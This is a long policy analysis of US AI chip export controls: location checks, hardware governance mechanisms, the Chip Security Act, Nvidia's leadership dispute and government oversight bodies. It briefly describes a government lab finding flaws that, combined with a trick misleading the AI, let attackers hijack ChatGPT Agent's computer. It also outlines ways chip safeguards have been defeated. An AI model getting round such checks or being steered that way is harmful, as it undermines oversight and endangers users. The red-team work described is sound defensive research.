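Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if the United States had gone on selling freely. Nvidia's earlier sales offer a rough guide. China used to provide 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept that share of the world's AI compute, it would have had the equivalent of 3 to 3.75 million H100s in early 2026, two to two and a half times what it did have. On the same formula as before, the controls would then have lengthened the American lead by

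ln 2 ÷ ln 5 = 0.43 years to ln 2.5 ÷ ln 5 = 0.57 years,

or five to seven months. The real gain may be nearer three months, since the observed lead is only about half of what the difference in compute predicts.

Even that estimate could be too high, because Chinese companies might not have bought so many chips. They have less to spend. In February 2025, Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, over three years, while the largest American cloud companies were each spending more than that in a single year. The estimate could also be too low. Without the controls on chipmaking machines, Huawei might now be producing several times as many chips, and without the controls on chips, Chinese developers would have had Blackwells, with mature software, as soon as American developers did.

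The controls have also changed too often for a simple before-and-after comparison. Chinese companies stockpiled chips ahead of each rule and could buy H800s and then H20s for much of the period. Installing new chips and training a model on them takes months, so today's models partly reflect the rules of a year or two ago.

The November rule may provide a better test once its licence requirement reaches existing data centres in February 2027. If Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier by renting chips, and the US government enforces the rule, their models should fall further behind from late 2027. Large sales of H200s to China in the meantime would hide the effect.

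## Can chips be located and their use checked?

To enforce the November rule and the older controls on shipments, the US government needs to know where chips are. BIS learns this mainly from exporters' paperwork and occasional visits to data centres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says BIS has such limited resources that a crackdown on smuggling has been almost impossible.

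Location verification would make the job easier, because a computer could check over the internet that a chip is where its owner says it is. Some researchers also want chips to record or limit what their owners do with them. Such a feature, in the chip or in its firmware (the basic software that controls it), is called a hardware-enabled mechanism.

### How a location check works

Recent AI chips contain a private key, a secret number that is supposed never to leave the chip. The chip can use it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it without learning the secret. A location check uses this in four steps:

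1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Since nobody could have predicted the number, the owner cannot have prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km of distance. Shenzhen is some 2,600 km from Singapore. A chip there cannot answer a Singapore server in less than

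2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds.

If the reply arrives after eight milliseconds, the chip is within 800 km of the server. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in mainland China.

The estimate usually places a chip farther away than it is, because cables take detours, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to sign. A chip that takes ten milliseconds to sign could appear 1,000 km too far away, so a slow reply doesn't prove smuggling. The owner can delay the reply but can hardly speed it up, except with a microwave or laser link through the air, where signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. With such a link, a reply from Shenzhen could take as little as about 17 milliseconds, so a cautious inspector would base the calculation on the higher speed.

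Measuring response delay works best for chips far from China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in little more than a millisecond to show that it was not in China. Satellite navigation would be more precise in principle, but its signals are weak indoors and easy to fake. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favors measuring delay.

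A fast reply proves that something holding the chip's key was near the server at that moment. The owner could move the chip the next day, so the server has to repeat the check. If someone copies the chip's key, a small computer in Singapore could answer while the chip runs in Shenzhen.

The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. If Alibaba rented Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia, those chips would have passed every test. A chip that never replies may be in China, but it may also be broken or in a warehouse. Even so, BIS could use a list of unresponsive chips to decide where to send its few inspectors.

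### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing to such a system in commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, a free service that Nvidia announced in December 2025. The customer installs a program on its servers, and the program reports each GPU's temperature, power use, workload and errors to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia presented it as an optional, read-only tool for keeping data centres running, and said its GPUs had no tracking hardware or "kill switches".

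Reuters reported at the time that the software could also estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that this is about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address, which is usually enough to identify the country. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Nvidia had shown the feature only in private and had not formally confirmed that the software could determine location.

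Nvidia's technical documents describe a related check, in which the chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result, and a server at Nvidia compares it with the expected values. Nvidia runs these checks daily or on request. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the signed result includes a one-time number, so an owner cannot send in an old reply. A location check uses the same exchange but also times the reply.

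The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, up to version 1.9, list a location field and signed inventory reports but no timing test. The service's agent now sorts machines into location groups automatically, which customers used to do by hand. But the agent is open-source software running on the customer's own computer, so a dishonest owner could alter the location unless it comes from a timed and signed reply. The signed firmware check works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. For an H100 or H200, the service provides an inventory without cryptographic proof.

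On November 30, 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was questioned in the House, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, but gave no start date. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's view that the programme is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Earlier in November, Nvidia had reportedly begun to require registration from Southeast Asian providers that wanted to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

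Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is roughly 1% of the world's AI compute in early 2026, and fewer chips than Megaspeed alone imported. The new requirement will raise the number, but it does not apply to companies that buy GPUs for their own use. Smugglers who buy through several intermediaries may also never deal with Nvidia. The requirement's effect will depend largely on how Nvidia treats customers who refuse to comply. It could deny them new chips and technical support, which legitimate companies badly need.

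Some of those companies seem willing to accept tracking if it gets them chips faster. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told the trade magazine CRN that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval. He also complained that the new export rules put honest customers through another layer of checks (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

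### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some kind of check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, then introduced a House version. The defence bill published on December 8, 2026 includes the act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

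Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which negotiators may since have changed. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable and with techniques that are already feasible. Companies would also have to tell Commerce if a chip turned up somewhere other than the place named in its licence, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill.

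The definition covers much more than features of the chip, despite the name. Commerce could choose the timed replies described above, data centre inspections, or statements by the companies themselves. These differ greatly in strength. A company that is hiding something can sign a false statement, and Rehman points out that it can move the evidence before a scheduled inspection. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and Commerce could address it by requiring surprise visits in its regulations. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that inspections will be necessary in any case for chips that owners keep off the internet for security.

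The chip industry opposes the act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

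Other evidence supports Foster's account, which would be weak evidence alone because he sponsors the bill and is describing a private conversation. Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also says working prototypes exist on H100s. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, two people with knowledge of its operations told Reuters in 2025 (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*).

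The association has a stronger case when it says "untested". Google tracks chips in its own buildings, where nobody is trying to deceive it, and no company has publicly shown a timed check on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might cheat. The trade groups want validation at a global scale before any mandate, but companies have little reason to run such a large trial until the law makes them, so this condition would delay the bill indefinitely. The bill partly addresses the complaint by requiring only feasible techniques, though this also lets companies argue for the weakest ones.

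### Signed usage records

Location matters for export controls, but a regulator worried about dangerous AI would rather know what the chips are computing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model, describes a way to check this without watching every chip constantly.

In Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware occasionally stores a "hash" of the model weights held in the chip's memory, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the weights. The developer keeps a full record of each training run: the data, the settings, and copies of the weights at regular intervals. Later, an inspector picks some chips at random and reads their stored fingerprints, and the developer has to show which run produced each one. The inspector then repeats short stretches of those runs on a trusted computer to confirm that the recorded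 data and settings lead from one copy of the weights to the next.

Large training runs are hard to hide from such a check because they use so many chips. Suppose a company owns one million H100s and secretly uses 32,000 of them, or 3.2%, for the 90-day run of 10^26 operations described earlier. If every chip stores at least one fingerprint during the run, an inspector who examines 100 random chips will include at least one from the secret run with a probability of

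1 − 0.968^100 = 96%.

The inspector needs a complete list of the company's chips, however, so someone still has to track sales and look for undeclared data centres.

Several parts of the scheme need more research. Two chips doing the same calculation often give slightly different results because they add numbers in a different order, so the inspector has to allow for small discrepancies without letting the developer exploit them. A developer might also try to fake a plausible record of a run that never took place. Repeating part of a run requires access to the weights and training data, which are a company's most valuable secrets, so the inspector would probably have to work in a secure facility that both sides trust.

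A simpler record would be a count of the chip's own operations, which the chip could total and sign every day. The totals would not reveal what the operations were for, but a regulator could use them to check whether a developer's chips had done enough work to train a model above a legal threshold.

### Limits on linking chips

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper, proposes a "fixed set" of chips that exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. An exporter could then sell a customer enough chips to run models or train small ones, but the customer would find it hard to combine them into a cluster for frontier training. The paper suggests BIS might exempt chips with such a limit from the usual export restrictions.

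Take a set of 256 H100s. At 40% utilisation it would need about 31 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the customer would have to join many sets together. In ordinary training, the sets would exchange their updates after every step. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, an update is two terabytes. If the outside connection carries one gigabit a second, each exchange takes

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 1.25 × 10^8 bytes per second = 16,000 seconds,

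or about four and a half hours. A run of 100,000 steps would spend 50 years on communication alone.

Better training methods could get around this limit. *DiLoCo* (2023), from Google DeepMind, trained language models on eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with about the same results. At that rate, the exchanges in the example would take 37 days instead of 50 years. The models tested had at most 400 million parameters, and the method may work less well for huge models or hundreds of groups. Still, a bandwidth limit that looks safe today could become useless in a few years, and nobody can tighten it after the sale unless the chip accepts new instructions.

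The H800, whose slow connections DeepSeek partly overcame with software, was a crude forerunner of this idea.

### Licences that expire

A stronger mechanism would make a chip stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence. The chip would generate a random number, which the owner would send to the licence issuer. The issuer would return a signed licence containing the same number and allowing a certain amount of use. The chip would check the signature, work until it had used up that amount, and then slow down or stop. The chip would not need to be online, because the owner can carry the messages between it and the issuer.

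*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing system that a manufacturer could install through a firmware update. Petrie estimates that existing chips could support it within a year if they verify their firmware, block a return to older versions and have secure memory for a counter. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all of these features. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes building thousands of small licence checks into the circuits of future chips, so that an attacker could not disable the system by breaking a single part.

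Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced GPUs. Somebody would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would be a much greater change than the Chip Security Act, because a location check helps the authorities find a smuggled chip, whereas an expired licence would make the chip useless even if nobody found it. Licensing would also let Washington cut off chips after they are sold, which it cannot do today.

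### How ready each mechanism is

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a CNAS report, found that much of the technology for such mechanisms was already in commercial use, since phones and data-centre chips routinely check signatures and refuse unapproved firmware. But the report warned that this security was not good enough against a government that possessed the chips, and recommended introducing the mechanisms in stages. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, which would put AI chips in a sealed enclosure with a separate processor that monitors their work and enforces rules, which its owners could inspect and later update.

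| Mechanism | Readiness | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Signed check of identity and firmware | In commercial use on Nvidia's newest chips | Basis for the other mechanisms |
| Timed location check | Prototypes, with no public test at large scale | Export enforcement |
| Fixed limits on linking chips | Crude versions sold to China; secure versions only designed | Mostly export enforcement |
| Signed usage records | Research designs with unsolved problems | AI safety |
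| Expiring licences | Designs for firmware and for new chips | Either, depending on the conditions |
| Sealed unit with a monitoring processor | Early research | Either |

A mechanism that needs only firmware could reach customers within a year or two. One that needs new circuits will take longer, because chips take years to design and the manufacturer has to plan the feature from the start.

### Tampering and security flaws

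The owner of a smuggled chip can spend years opening and probing it. Most security features in data-centre chips protect customers from hackers and from each other, and they are weaker against an owner with laboratory equipment. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data travelling between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered signing keys from Intel processors and used them to undermine the protected environment that Nvidia's GPUs rely on for confidential work. They did not extract a key from the GPU itself, but the attack shows that someone with physical access can cheaply defeat a system that cloud companies trust.

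The time and money needed to attack each chip matter more than whether an attack is possible. If a laboratory needs a week to extract a key and sometimes destroys the chip, a smuggler with 20,000 chips would struggle to attack them all. A flaw in the firmware is more dangerous, because one program might then disable the checks on every chip. For example, in 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming chips that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Weeks later it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had found a way to bypass the limit completely. AI chips could be much better protected than gaming chips, but a government would also try harder to defeat the protection than cryptocurrency miners did.

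CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* finds that the draft Chip Security Act does not specify how to verify a chip's location once someone has broken into its secure part, or what happens to a user who sends false signals. The draft does require Commerce to ensure that the verification mechanisms create no new weaknesses that hackers could exploit, and it postpones more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, until after a feasibility study.

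That caution is sensible because the mechanisms carry very different risks. A location check only shows where a chip is, so a hacker who took over the server could locate chips but not control them. A hacker who stole the signing key for expiring licences could keep smuggled chips running. One who shut down the licensing server could eventually stop data centres around the world, including any that hospitals or armed forces depended on. To reduce these risks, several organisations could share control of the key, and licences could last for months to give owners time to react to a failure, though this would also give smugglers more time.

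### Privacy and China's suspicion of back doors

A location check only needs to reveal the chip's identity and how long it takes to reply. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including data on power and workload that a competitor or spy might use to work out when a company was training a large model. Foreign customers who rent out GPUs will now have to send such data to an American company. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that they can see what it collects, but they still have to trust Nvidia with the data.

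Chinese officials have treated chip tracking as a possible security threat. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, or hidden ways to access or control the chip, and pointed to American lawmakers' demands for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its products had any back doors and said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed that American officials were discussing software or hardware changes to improve tracking, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

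Nobody has published evidence of a back door in the H20. But China's concern is not absurd, given that Foster wants chips to need a licence to operate and that researchers openly describe designs for off-switches. Beijing also wants companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave the regulator another reason to raise the alarm, and outsiders can't easily separate the two motives.

The objection matters most for legal sales. If every H200 came with an American tracking system, the Chinese government would have another reason to discourage companies from buying it, and supporters of exports would lose some of the market they hope to keep. CSIS worries that customers in friendly countries might also lose trust in American chips. The effect on smuggling would probably be small, because buyers of smuggled chips already accept legal risks and high prices to get Nvidia's products.

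Nvidia could reduce the suspicion somewhat by publishing the design of a location check, letting foreign experts test it, and showing that it cannot change how the chip works. Reassuring a Chinese buyer about expiring licences would be much harder, because their purpose is to make it possible to stop the chip.

### Chips already sold

New rules will do little about chips already in China. Their owners have no reason to install an agent or accept firmware that limits the chips, and Nvidia cannot force an update on a machine that never connects to its servers. Older chips in other countries are easier to reach, because their owners want updates and support, but some lack the necessary security features.

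This problem will shrink quickly if the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. Chips sold before a given date would then make up about 30% of the stock a year later and 9% after two years (1 ÷ 3.3^2), even if none wore out. If Commerce took the full year the March version allows, exporters would have to comply by about the end of 2027, and by the end of 2029 most chips abroad could have some form of check. But the old chips would still work, and would become more useful as training methods improved.

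### Safety or export enforcement

Location checks contribute to AI safety mainly by making export controls harder to evade. Under the earlier assumptions, smuggling at the median estimate shortened the American lead by about two months, so even perfect checks would have preserved only about that much. The gain could be larger if smuggling has increased. A longer lead is worth having if it makes American developers more careful, but the checks do not directly affect how careful they are.

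The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, while most AI chips stay in the United States. A company in Texas could train the world's most dangerous model on chips that had never been checked. A regulator would need usage records from American data centres to address that risk. Signed counts would let officials verify the totals that developers calculate themselves under state laws. The same records could also help verify an international agreement.

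Usage records can show how much training a developer did, and perhaps with what data, but they cannot show whether the resulting model is safe, so officials would still have to test it.

An issuer of expiring licences might refuse to renew one because the chip had moved to China, or because its owner had trained a very large model without the required safety tests. Foster's planned bill is a response to smuggling. Whether it would also make AI safer depends on what owners must show to get a licence and whether the rule applies to American companies.

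## Does partnership with chip firms make the government a stricter supervisor?

Location checks and usage records would do little unless the US government enforced them against American chip companies. It also subsidises some of those companies, owns shares in Intel and takes a 25% share of Nvidia's H200 sales to China. These ties could make its supervision stricter or weaker.

Partnership with chip firms could make the government a stricter supervisor, because officials who negotiate grants and licences learn about a company's plans, factories and customers. A company that wants help from Washington also has a reason to accept safety rules it would otherwise fight. But partnership also gives the government an interest in the company's success. Sales bring it revenue, a rising share price makes the president's policy look good, and a scandal embarrasses everyone who backed the company.

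Partnership could help officials find violations early, act on them quickly and ask for safety measures in return for support, or it could make them slow to enforce rules that threaten sales. Some history points to the worse outcome. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it was too easy on the industry. The Minerals Management Service both collected royalties from offshore oil companies and policed their safety, and the Interior Department broke it up after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

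### Huang's return to Nvidia

Partnership with chip firms can weaken the government's incentive to supervise them strictly. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses. The government therefore stood to earn money from sales that its export controls were meant to restrict. That same month, it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, which gave it a financial interest in the company's success. Partnership may also give officials better information about the firms, but this makes supervision stricter only if officials act on it.

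On November 17 Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the company did not intend to bring Huang back. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* reports that Trump argued publicly for Huang's return all that week, and Semafor reported that Trump also joined a board meeting by telephone. Administration officials spent the last weekend working out a strategy and offered the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. The directors then voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, six days after Jones's statement.

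In its announcement, Nvidia said the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident on that basis that Huang's return posed no national security risk. It did not name the officials or describe their evidence. Trump also cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence of Huang breaking the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

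The assurances mattered to the directors personally because shareholders can sue directors who ignore signs of serious wrongdoing. In *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026), Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, says the board could have been liable for a failure of oversight if it had not pushed Huang out. Lipton thinks his return became inevitable once that danger had passed. Directors could tell a court that they had relied in good faith on an official's assurance, though it would not give them immunity.

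At the time, the Justice Department was still examining what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed's alleged smuggling, the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether Nvidia had misled investors, and a committee of Nvidia's independent directors had not finished its own inquiry. The attorney general had vouched for the head of a company that the Justice Department was investigating. If prosecutors later found evidence against Huang, they would have to contradict their boss and the president.

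The investigations continued despite the assurances. Trump said that Nvidia should keep reviewing its compliance with export controls, and two weeks later prosecutors brought new charges in the Megaspeed case, though not against Nvidia or Huang.

The episode also shows that a company can gain this kind of protection without a formal partnership, because any president would worry about a company whose troubles can move the whole market. The government owned no Nvidia shares. But Nvidia's stock rose more than 30% on the day Huang returned, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 4.7%, according to WDBO's *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026).

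### Commerce and the Megaspeed investigation

The Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed is a more direct test, because enforcing export controls is its job. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and inspected it in June 2025, but did not add it to the Entity List until 17 months later, on the day Huang returned to Nvidia. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury, State and Defense departments had urged Commerce for months to act. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that it would be unusual for Commerce to disregard such advice.

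Investigators sometimes postpone a listing to avoid alerting a suspect. That would not explain most of this delay, because agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's head in June 2025. The delay may have done limited harm, since Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, but other suppliers of American technology could still deal with the company.

Nvidia's contacts with the investigators have attracted the most suspicion. According to a New York Times report that two House Democrats cited, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, approached the investigators directly in August 2025 and indicated that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had authorised this. A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorised the approach, and that when he learned of it he told the investigators to handle the case "strictly by the book". Teter testified that he had wanted to find out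 what was happening and whether Nvidia could help, and that he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing.

Commerce later handed the case to the Justice Department. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons cite reports that the investigation changed after Nvidia's contacts with Commerce. This timing does not prove that Nvidia caused the change. But the House Democrats also asked whether Nvidia had received confidential information about the evidence or the targets. If it had, a partnership that is supposed to help the government learn about the company would have given Nvidia information about its supervisor's plans.

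Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick will have to answer such questions before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. Primack reports that Lutnick agreed to testify, backed out, and agreed again after the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened him with a subpoena. Members of Congress have told Lutnick to preserve records of the department's dealings with Nvidia. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat who is likely to oversee Commerce's funding from January, says he is prepared to withhold some of it. Other lawmakers have suggested taking export controls away from Lutnick or removing him from office. The White House says Trump has complete confidence in Lutnick.

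Republicans have been among the harshest critics. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" in the department. Criticism from the president's own party is harder to dismiss as an attempt to damage him, though Cotton was already sponsoring a bill to tighten chip enforcement.

### What the government and the president stand to gain

The government earns money when Nvidia sells H200s to China, and the sums are large compared with what it spends on enforcement. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2024. A 25% share yields that much on sales of

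$191 million ÷ 0.25 = $764 million,

or about 25,000 chips at $30,000 each. The money goes to the Treasury, so the BIS official who reviews a licence gains nothing by approving it. Any temptation affects the president and the commerce secretary, who decide how many sales to allow.

Two Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, are investigating these sales. In a November letter on the website of the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they wrote that Commerce had approved exports to Chinese companies with government and military ties, including front companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. They had only just opened their inquiry and relied partly on press reports. If they are right, Commerce failed to make simple checks on sales from which the government was taking a share.

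A federal stake in Nvidia would greatly increase the government's interest. Trump told the New York Post on November 24 that he had thought about asking for one and that it was "probably not too late". *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that he had not yet raised the idea with Nvidia, and that nobody has said how large the stake would be or how the government would pay for it. *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026) reports that Bessent has warned against it.

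Nvidia was worth $5.8 trillion in early October 2026. A stake of 9.9%, the same as in Intel, would then have been worth about $574 billion. If a stricter export rule lowered Nvidia's value by 5%, the government would lose

$574 billion × 0.05 = $28.7 billion

on paper, more than the $27.6 billion total of all its company deals up to the end of July. Officials would have to weigh that loss each time they considered a new rule.

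Paying for Nvidia shares would be another problem. The government obtained its Intel shares in exchange for grants it had already promised, but Nvidia has no such grants. Unless Congress provided hundreds of billions of dollars, the government would have to settle for a much smaller stake or offer something else of value, such as permission to export. Primack argues that Trump now has leverage over Huang and has already shown that he can push Nvidia's board around. A stake obtained in exchange for export permission would give the government a lasting interest in the sales it had just allowed.

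Trump also owns Nvidia shares himself. His annual disclosure report showed at least $12 million worth at the end of 2025, according to ABC News reporters in the WDBO article. *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Trump, 2026) lists a purchase of between $1 million and $5 million of Nvidia stock on February 10, 2026. A Washington Post review put the holding at between $13 million and $62 million at the end of August, up from at most $1.3 million at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Disclosure Review Suggests Trump Held Up to $62 Million in Nvidia Stock* (2026). The range is wide because the forms report values only in brackets.

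The White House says that independent managers run the portfolio with computer models that copy market indexes, and that Trump and his family have no influence over it. The February purchase is consistent with this, since his accounts bought shares in Adobe, Boeing, Costco, Dell and many other companies on the same day. Mollman's *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX* notes that nothing in his disclosures shows he directed a trade or used inside information.

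But Trump can have a conflict of interest no matter who places the orders. Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Newsweek that Trump or his appointees might pursue policies that raise the value of Trump's stocks. A $12 million holding would have gained about $3.6 million on the day Huang returned. The shares are a small part of Trump's wealth, so they may not have influenced him, but the public cannot check. The main federal conflict-of-interest law would make most officials sell such shares or stay out of the decision, but it exempts the president.

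### Stricter rules in the same month

The strongest evidence that the government can be strict with Nvidia also comes from November. The BIS rule on remote access took effect four days before Huang returned, and it will probably cost Nvidia some sales in Southeast Asia. Commerce also blacklisted a company that was once Nvidia's largest customer in the region.

Nvidia tightened its own supervision too. The board formed a National Security and Export Control Committee of only independent directors and began looking for the company's first chief compliance officer, who will report to a committee of the board. That should give the officer some independence from Huang. A week later, Nvidia announced that companies abroad that rent out its chips would have to use its tracking software.

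Partnership probably explains little of this. Trump and Huang had been making deals since the summer of 2025, but these steps all came within five weeks of October 29, 2026, when the New York Times made the security concern public. BIS may have been working on its rule for months before that, as agencies usually do. Preparation time is a weaker explanation for why Commerce waited until late November to list Megaspeed, and Cotton has asked why it took a public scandal. Much of the pressure came from reporters, Congress and other departments, which had no chip deals to protect.

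The new posts may also be weaker than they sound. Nvidia still has to find its compliance officer, and the directors who will oversee exports sit on the same board that changed its mind about Huang within a week.

### The White House Accord

Enforcing export controls does not make an AI model safe. The administration's main agreement on model safety is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

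A White House task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On December 3 it agreed the first deadlines with the companies:

- By December 31, 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and hire an outside auditor to do the same.
- By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.
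- The companies also set a January date for reviews by their boards, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports.

This is the clearest example of the government using its influence over AI companies for safety. Outside auditors could find problems that a company had missed or ignored. They could start work within months, while a federal law might take years.

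*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord has no penalties for a company that misses a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Each company hires its own auditor, who may not want to lose the client. The auditors are also due a month before the standards for internal controls, so at first they may have no common standard to audit against.

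The administration made Nvidia hand over a quarter of its H200 revenue, and research companies hand over shares, in exchange for things they wanted. It could have set binding safety conditions in the same way but chose not to. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered giving the accord legal force, which would remove part of this objection.

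The accord has little to do with Nvidia's main business. The December deadlines concern the safety of each company's AI models. Nvidia develops models, but it earns most of its money from chips, and the deadlines do not require it to check who uses those chips or for what.

### CAISI

A government laboratory does not depend on the companies it tests for its income. The federal one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the name, and said the old approach had used national security as a cover for regulation. CAISI now focuses on security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on comparing American models with foreign ones.

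CAISI's work shows how cooperation with companies can help. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the AI could take over the agent's computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A hostile regulator with no access to the product might have taken much longer to find them.

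CAISI is tiny, however. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 budget, while Commerce has paid Intel almost 800 times as much. Britain gave £100 million in initial funding to the team that became its equivalent of CAISI.

The centre also has little power over the companies it tests. Under the June 2026 order, developers decide whether to let the government examine a model before release. The administration finished the framework for these previews in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but they remain voluntary. If CAISI found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could warn the developer and other officials, but the order would not let it stop the release.

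Lutnick oversees CAISI, BIS and the offices that award chip grants. A damaging test result for an American model could hurt the exports his department promotes. CAISI's best-known comparisons have found fault with Chinese models, which creates no such problem for him. That does not make the results wrong, but the department would find it harder to publish equally harsh findings about an American company it supports.

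### Have developers used their lead to slow down?

The safety argument for an American lead depends on developers using some of that lead to be careful. The best early example is GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and then spent more than six months testing and adjusting before release, when no competitor had a model as good. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That may be partly true, but the change also fits Anthropic's claim that close competition shortens testing. Most of the competitors were American, though, so a longer lead over China would not have removed them.

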